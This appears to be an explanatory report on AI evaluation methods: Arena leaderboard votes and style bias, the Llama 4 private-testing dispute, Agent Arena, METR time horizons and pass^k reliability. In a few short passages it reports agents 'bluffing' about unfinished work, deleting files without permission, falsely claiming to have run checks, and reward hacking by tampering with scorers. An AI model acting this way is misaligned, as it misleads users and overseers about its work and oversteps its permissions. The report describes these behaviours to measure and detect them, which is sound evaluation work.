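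Voters as a group can also become harsher over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. It also rose by 1.9 points a month among votes from the same network address, which suggests that individual voters were getting harsher, although several people can share an address.

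Harder questions could also explain the rise. Chen and colleagues still found it after controlling for language and difficulty labels, but they can't rule out this explanation completely because their data didn't include the prompt text. The ranking weakened less than the verdicts did, as the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

This drift can hide progress. The researchers estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a lead of roughly 220 rating points. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end, so judging by the dissatisfaction rate alone, models hadn't improved.

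### Length, formatting and tone

In summer 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was clearly better. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

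$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma \cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases, and $\gamma$ is the weight that voters seem to give to each difference. For length, $z$ starts from the difference divided by the total, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but negligible between answers of 500 and 520. Estimating the strengths and style weights together means that a model no longer gets credit for wins that the length of its answers can explain.

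Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points. Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

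| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |

The style-controlled ranking may undervalue models whose answers are longer because they explain more. LMSYS acknowledged this and said that it would need randomised trials to separate the effect of style from that of substance.

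Arena later found that tone also affects votes. It had a language model classify the tone of answers, and very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. When Arena controlled for tone and emoji as well as formatting, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. These results are consistent with the earlier experiment in which people judged humanlike chatbots to be no more competent, since voters can prefer a cheerful answer without thinking the model that wrote it is more competent.

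These corrections require someone to decide in advance which features to count. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for these features. A language model reads pairs of answers and suggests traits on which they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models then score each pair on each trait, with the answers shown in both orders as a check. Finally, a regression tests whether the scores predict which answer people chose.

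VibeCheck examined votes between Llama 3 70B and two rivals, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama 3 was about as popular as both, although they outscored it on tests such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Llama's answers were funnier, used more formatting and examples, and lectured less about ethics, all of which voters tended to like. Predictions based on these traits were right 80% of the time about which model had written an answer, but only 61% of the time about which answer won the vote. Guessing would be right about half the time. Style therefore explains some of Llama 3's popularity, but most individual votes depended on other things, such as correctness, personal taste and chance.

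Voters' preferences also depended on the task. Humour and emotion helped in writing and general chat but hurt in science and programming, where careful reasoning mattered most. Dunlap and colleagues point out that these findings are all correlational. An accurate answer may also be more engaging because it is clearer, so votes attributed to engagement may partly be due to accuracy.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the best of 27

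Developers, like researchers, can see what voters prefer. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and an "experimental" version that people couldn't download placed near the top of the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to change its rules (Willison, 2025). The experimental version was also one of the models that fell in the rankings when Arena controlled for tone.

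The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in March alone. Developers could enter several versions under false names, look at the scores and publish only the one they liked best.

Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest rating inflates that rating, even if the versions are identical. If a developer enters 27 copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and luck typically moves each measured rating by about 10 points, the average will be close to 1,200 but the highest will be about 1,220. The 10-point figure is close to the error in a test that Singh and colleagues ran on the site. The expected gain is about 6 points with two copies and about 15 with ten. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it can move a model up several places where ratings are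 close together.

If the versions really differ, the developer gains more, because the winner is also likely to be the version voters like best. New votes after the release will remove the part of the lead that came from luck, but not the part that came from voters preferring the model, even if they prefer it because developers tuned it to please them.

LMArena answered the paper point by point in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

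| What Singh and colleagues reported | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few large developers tested many private versions and could withhold scores | Any developer may do so if there is capacity, under rules public since March 2024. Large labs build more models |
| In a simulation, testing ten versions added about 100 points | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks with fresh votes |
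| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them | The margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise |
| A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while Reka's peak was 3.3% | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience |
| Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models made up 40.9%, counting those such as Llama whose weights are public |
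| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% | The test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes |
| The site had quietly retired 205 of 243 models but listed only 47 | It would mark retired models clearly |

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

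LMArena has the better case on the size of the bonus. The paper's 100-point figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, and elsewhere the paper gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena's 11-point figure is the gain from picking the highest-rated of 50 identical copies if luck moved each rating by about 5 points, which is plausible with 3,000 votes. But calling the gap between identical copies "noise" doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise by picking the highest score.

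The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues counted 29.7% of the data for models with public weights and another 8.9% for fully open-source ones. The total, 38.6%, is close to LMArena's figure. Their criticism of unequal access is stronger. A rule that lets everyone enter many versions still favours companies that have many to enter, and Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

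Access matters because developers can learn from the prompts. In the training experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-style prompts more than doubled, while its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena is right that no people voted in this test, so it can't show how many rating points the training would add on the site. The results do suggest that a model can get better at the kind of question Arena users ask without gaining general knowledge. Developers can also partly predict those questions, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

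Retired models can distort the rankings because their ratings come from the questions people asked at the time, and those questions change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have gotten little credit for it, and its old results would still affect the ratings of every model it had been compared with.

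Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several changes the site has since made to its methods. In July 2025 it improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from counting too much, and it tightened its filter for excess copies of common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. In September it began filtering out people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary. It also added a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release, which stays until enough new votes arrive. The label addresses scores that were high by luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to limit private versions and publish every score, and in its reply LMArena agreed to neither.

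### Where votes and correctness part

It is harder to establish how well the votes track correctness. Chiang and colleagues found that early votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but experts who compare two answers are also expressing a preference. People also cite the 98.6% correlation between the leaderboard and Arena-Hard, the set of 500 fixed prompts in the training experiment. In Arena-Hard, an AI judge picks the better answer, so the correlation shows that the judge can predict the crowd's ranking, but both could share the same mistakes.

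In July 2026, Arena published a more direct test, which used AI systems with web search to check 1.3 million factual claims that models made in about 130,000 text battles. Around 87% of the claims were true. Arena then counted the model whose claims were more likely to be true on average as the winner of each battle, and used these results to calculate a second set of ratings, based on factual accuracy.

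The two sets of ratings had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factual accuracy counted for more. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest were generally more accurate. Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had become steadily more accurate.

This is good evidence that voters miss factual errors, though accuracy by this measure isn't the same as usefulness. The method never penalises a model for refusing to answer, because a refusal makes no false claims. A long, useful answer gives a model more chances to be wrong. For that reason Arena combines the two ratings, with a default weight of 25% for accuracy, but users have to switch on the combined ranking.

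The text leaderboard is therefore good evidence of which answers its users prefer, especially when the gaps are large and style control is on, but much weaker evidence of which answers are true. The audit also didn't test whether a model could finish a long piece of work, and votes on short chats barely measure that.

### From votes on answers to records of work

The site has moved towards practical work in stages. In WebDev Arena, which opened in late 2024, two models build a web page from the same prompt and the user picks the better result. Willison noted that it really tested three particular web tools. Its successor, Code Arena, came out in November 2025. According to TestingCatalog (2025), it also records how models plan, build and debug an application. A page that doesn't load is easier to notice than a false date, so these votes should depend more on whether the product works. Users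 can still miss a security hole or a bug on a page they never open.

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, doesn't use votes between pairs at all. People bring their own work, and the site randomly assigns a model to each session. As Arena (2026) explains, the first version measured five things:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised or complained about the result
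- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the average across a baseline mix of models. If users approved 70% of tasks with one model and 62% across the mix, that model's score would be 8 percentage points. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because no model is deliberately given easier tasks. In one week, users gave the agents 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research.

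Two of the measures turned out to be flawed, even though they used real work and random assignment. The measure for corrections gave a model credit for fixing mistakes but none for avoiding them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The measure for failed commands likewise ignored sessions without failures. Arena redefined both in autumn 2026, and many models changed position on the command measure.

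By 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points but came second on task completion, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Twelve of the top 15 models on the index were also in the top 15 for task completion, partly because task completion is part of the index.

Other tests can rank models differently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent of three leading models on short, easy questions, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Arena's ranking by coding task completion reverses that order for the highest-placed versions of the three models. The tasks and settings differ, so neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but a buyer who needs a coding agent would learn little from *Humanity's First Exam*.

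Users' approval is also an imperfect sign that a job is done. Agents sometimes leave part of a task unfinished and present it as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". If the user doesn't notice and clicks approve, a measure based on approval counts the task as a success. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index to look for such behaviour directly. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

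Some newer rankings score models without new human votes. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the AutoEvals that appeared in July 2026 use reward models trained on millions of past preferences. They can score a new model quickly, but this training will probably give them the voters' bias toward long, cheerful answers.

Arena raised $150 million in January 2026, and by June its annualized revenue was $100 million. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks. Outsiders can check its calculations because it has released its ranking code and the full history of its leaderboards, but it is harder for them to check which versions of a model a paying customer tried privately first.

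## Timed task suites and the length of task AI can finish

A user's approval is a weak sign that an agent has finished a long job. A success rate is better, but it depends on how hard the tasks are. An agent that completes 60% of two-day projects is much more capable than one that completes 60% of five-minute errands. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures each task by how long a human expert needs to do it. It then estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon.

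METR's chart of these horizons has been very influential. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped build support for slowing AI development.

### How METR measures a horizon

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and look up fewer things.

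The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR counts a task as long only if its parts are connected, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

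Next, METR times people on the tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it finds them mainly through its staff's professional networks. Candidates need a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant work, and they must pass a qualifying task in their field. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to be quick. Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

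METR first runs a new model on a small practice set, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and text. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that the time horizon already includes self-correction, since an agent that makes a mistake and repairs it still succeeds.

The scaffold makes some difference to the measured horizon. When METR changed its testing software in January 2026, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the old tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78. Two of the five models METR compared did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, though, o3's horizon was nearly the same with either software, at 116 and 119 minutes.

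Before METR accepts the scores, it looks for reward hacking, which means getting points without doing the work, for example by tampering with the scoring program. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review each one and decide whether to change the score. They also check whether the agent used up the amount of text it was allowed. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

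Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. Many tasks belong to a family of similar ones, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of nine then counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### Reading the 50% and 80% points

The curve gives the chance $p$ that an agent completes a task that takes a human expert time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}}$$

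$T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the value of $t$ at which the fraction is 1/2. The exponent $b$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, since doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by $2^b$. This is ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, written with the horizon as an explicit parameter.

Two imaginary agents with the same one-hour horizon show why $b$ matters.

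| Human time for the task | Success if $b=1$ | Success if $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $T_{80} = T_{50}/4^{1/b}$. This is 15 minutes for the first agent and 30 minutes for the second. Someone who wants to hand over half-hour jobs would prefer the second agent, although a chart of 50% horizons would show the two as equal.

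The two horizons in published pairs for real models are also far apart. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) collected the figures for the other two models in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model, on METR's original suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 55 minutes | about 20 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
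| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon is almost two and a half times Claude's at a 50% success rate but only a quarter longer at 80%. Some of the difference between these ratios may come from a curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, because the o3 and GPT-5 figures predate the correction. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over time and expects the same at higher success rates, but it doesn't have enough tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

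An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance at each one. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success probabilities that the fitted curves imply. Whether a particular agent can do a particular task evidently depends on something besides how long the task takes people.

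METR's logistic curve is not based on a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied that curve to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and also tried one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave similar model rankings and horizons, but they differ more on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon. With a one-hour horizon, exponential decay predicts a 0.4% chance of success on an eight-hour task, while the logistic curve with $b=1$ predicts 11%. A horizon is therefore a more reliable guide to performance on tasks near the middle of the curve than on much longer ones.

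### From minutes to a working week

METR's first paper on time horizons, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, came out in March 2025. It covered models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

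In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates with a larger suite. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Below are some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
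| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Each new estimate falls within the old interval, but most older models' estimates went down and most newer models' went up, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks therefore made a large difference, raising the horizon's estimated yearly growth from a factor of about 4.6 to 6.9. For models released since 2024, the new doubling time was 89 days. The figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR carried over the oldest models' scores without retesting them.

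METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and accepts that this changes what it is estimating. The revision also isn't independent confirmation of the trend, because *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) found that the two releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

The new suite was soon too easy. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, gave a middle estimate of 24 hours for the record at the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had been estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

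The interval is that wide because the model fails too few tasks. METR needs both tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't to estimate the 50% point, and a model that solves nearly everything fails few of them. The estimate then depends on a handful of very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. The human times for those tasks are also the least certain. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

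The method was designed to avoid saturation but ran into it anyway. Although human time has no upper limit as a scale, someone still has to build the longest tasks and find experts willing to spend a week on each.

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026 and presented results from TH2, a new suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

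The original estimate of the doubling time was seven months, but some news reports gave it as four, which made this change look small. Four months is close to the January 2026 estimate for models since 2023, which had a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. The new doubling time of about 110 days is just inside that interval, so the update is better evidence that fast growth has continued than that it has sped up again. The human times at the top of the new range are also partly estimates.

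### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included tasks that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

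Models would be expected to do worse at work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a good score. That works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answer at once. A research direction may take months to show results, and even then people may disagree about whether it was a good choice.

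Accounts of the evaluation-design task conflict. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. According to Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar. These statements could all be roughly true if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would use, or if the staff's judgment covered an earlier group of models. Until this can be checked against METR's own wording, the defensible reading is that models have improved at this work but none has clearly passed.

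METR had begun to use this kind of task before the update. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, its five tasks included a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings and a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Judgement tasks are more like the work that people hope or fear AI will take over, but they lack some of the time horizon's advantages. Raters have to agree on what is good, there are few tasks, and results such as "borderline above the bar" aren't numerical. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has also studied agent reliability, welcomed the move to more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

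### How good is the stopwatch?

The method depends on the human times, which METR treats as exact when it fits the curve. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examines what happens to the results if those times are inexact. A task's time may come from only a few people or from a guess, and METR's average leaves out people who tried the task and failed.

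The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler ran, but the horizons changed much more. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, which makes sense because the people who failed would probably have needed longer than those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be a little over two hours or more than eleven.

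There is a simple reason why the trend survives. If every human time is too short by the same factor $c$, every horizon is too short by that factor as well, and on a logarithmic chart

$$\log_2(c\,T_{50}) = \log_2 c + \log_2 T_{50}$$

The line moves up, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises a plausible source of such an error but couldn't test it, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If the recorded times are right for short tasks but only half what a typical expert would need for day-long ones, the chart understates how fast horizons have grown. METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

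METR's times may also err in the other direction, because its testers start each task without prior context. METR says the times probably overstate how long the work takes someone who does it every day, and that a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours for a newcomer or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code might finish in a fraction of that time, so a manager who reads "a working week" should not assume it means a week for the team's most experienced engineer.

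Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested a different assumption. METR's curve treats each doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. They let the data decide, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In place of the logarithm of human time they put a flexible function $f$, shared by all the systems:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

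Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls with difficulty. METR's assumption implies that $f$ is a straight line. The estimated $f$ was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

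To check that they weren't just fitting noise, they hid whole families of tasks, fitted the curves to the remaining tasks and predicted the hidden results. Their versions predicted better than a standard METR-type curve on all twelve measures they used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

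The finding matters more for interpreting past progress than for assessing today's models. The growth in horizons from the few minutes of the GPT-4 era probably reflects less improvement than the chart suggests. Models with horizons of many hours are well past the flat stretch, but nobody knows whether there is another at longer task lengths. A suite of week-long tasks could contain a stretch where horizons rise quickly with little improvement, or a steep one where they seem to stall. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They want METR to publish the relationship between time and difficulty next to the horizons, so that readers can see where a doubling reflects less improvement.

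### Exponential in what?

The flat stretch is an example of a wider problem that Gregory Lewis raised in an August 2026 critique. Capability has no fixed unit, and nobody has shown that doubling task length from 4 minutes to 8 takes as much improvement as doubling it from 4 hours to 8.

Whether progress looks exponential or linear depends on the choice of measure. In METR's curve, an agent's ability can be written as $a = \log_2 T_{50}$. If $T_{50}$ doubles every four months, $a$ goes up by 1 every four months, so the same data show exponential growth in hours and linear growth in ability. On any one fixed task, the odds of success also grow exponentially, while their logarithm rises linearly and the success rate flattens out as it gets close to 100%.

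Nguyen and Fithian took the ability estimates from their own model, which doesn't require time and difficulty to be proportional, and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The rescaled estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well while its labels in minutes are only roughly right. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index is broader than METR's measure but harder to interpret, because it isn't tied to anything outside the tests.

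The lack of a unit is a serious objection to the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the claim that agents now complete technical tasks that take people days, up from minutes or perhaps an hour two years ago. Employers pay by the hour, so it is reasonable to care about human time even if it is a poor measure of intelligence. METR mostly keeps to the second claim. It describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, and in January 2026 Thomas Kwa wrote a note responding to people who had read too much into the horizon.

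The method works only if the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI reasonably well, and outside software it sometimes doesn't. METR tried the method on other kinds of tasks and found similar exponential trends in several of them, though the horizons differed greatly in length. On questions about videos, however, human time barely predicted whether the AI succeeded, and METR doubted that a horizon made sense there. Nguyen and Fithian cite later work that found the same weakness across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

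### Passing the tests and doing the job

Like most benchmarks, METR's suite consists of self-contained tasks that are easy to check. METR calls them "cleaner" than real paid work. Even within the original suite, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

METR has also compared automatic grading with holistic grading, in which a person judges whether the work as a whole is usable, and reports that agents perform substantially worse under holistic grading. In its August 2025 comparison, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge as it stood. The usual faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. The sample is small and the model is old, so the percentages don't carry over to current agents. Current agents might still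 fail in the same way, because automatic tests check whether code gives the right output, not whether it is easy to maintain.

This changes what a time horizon means to a buyer. Suppose a test scores an agent as finishing half of all eight-hour tasks, but a person then needs an hour to clean up each success. The agent may still be worth having, but "can do eight hours of work" would not describe it well. METR's trials of how much time developers save measure an agent's usefulness more directly.

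Developers have started to measure horizons on their own staff's work, and the results are much shorter than a projection of METR's chart. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google with this projection, which used the Epoch index to estimate the best models' horizons on METR's scale. The projected 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The central estimates for internal tasks were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the projection was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

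Naam's comparison is too weak to support his conclusion that influential charts of AI progress are badly misleading. METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and in the summer of 2026 it was warning readers not to rely on any estimate above 16 hours. The ratio also depends on which models Naam compares. When he matched the projection to the models that the companies had tested, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Employees may also give an agent badly described or impossible tasks, which METR's quality checks are meant to remove.

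Even so, a gap of thirty times or more is too large for the projection to explain entirely. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and METR had long said that horizons across all economically valuable work would probably vary by several orders of magnitude. METR's trend is the best available evidence on whether AI is getting better at self-contained technical work that a computer can check, and it shows very fast improvement. People deciding how long a job to give an AI would learn more from timing a few of their own jobs.

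## Running the same task many times

Time horizons and almost all benchmark scores are averages over many tasks. A manager can't use them to predict whether an agent that got the monthly report right in October will get it right again in November. Evaluators have to give the agent the same task many times to find that out.

### Two agents that average 60%

Suppose agent A always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four, while agent B solves each of the ten tasks 60% of the time. Both average 60%, so a benchmark that reports average success would rank them equally. But if each task is run eight times, A solves six of the tasks on every attempt, while B has only about a 1.7% chance of doing so on any given task, assuming the attempts are independent.

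| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 0.60 | 0.017 |

Agent B's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is $1-0.4^8$, or 0.999, and its chance of succeeding all eight times is $0.6^8$, or 0.017. Agent A gets the same score on all three measures because its results never change when a task is repeated. Agent B will eventually solve almost any task, but it isn't reliable on any of them.

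If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ and its attempts are independent, then across $T$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} p_i^k$$

A and B are the two extremes. With an average of 60%, pass^8 can be anything from 0.017 to 0.60, depending on how the failures are spread across tasks. Raising a published average to the eighth power therefore gives the lowest possible value, which may be far below the actual one. Evaluators don't know each task's true success rate $p_i$, so they run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes, and calculate the fraction of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes, which is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

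### Customer service and τ-bench

Researchers began reporting pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test by Yao and colleagues that simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. A language model plays a customer who has a history and a request, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent must question the customer, look up records, follow the company's rules and change the database. A program then compares the database with the correct final state.

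Consistency matters in this job because many customers make the same request. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, with the same facts and policy. The scoring misses some mistakes, though. An agent that forgets to check the customer's identity but makes the right change still passes, because it leaves the database in the correct state.

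Newer tests also use this measure. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports some scores for GPT-5.5, released that April. On a banking version of τ-bench, the model succeeded on about 37% of attempts, and on all four attempts at about 21% of tasks. An agent like B with the same average would have succeeded on all four attempts at only 2% of tasks, so most of GPT-5.5's failures must have come from particular tasks.

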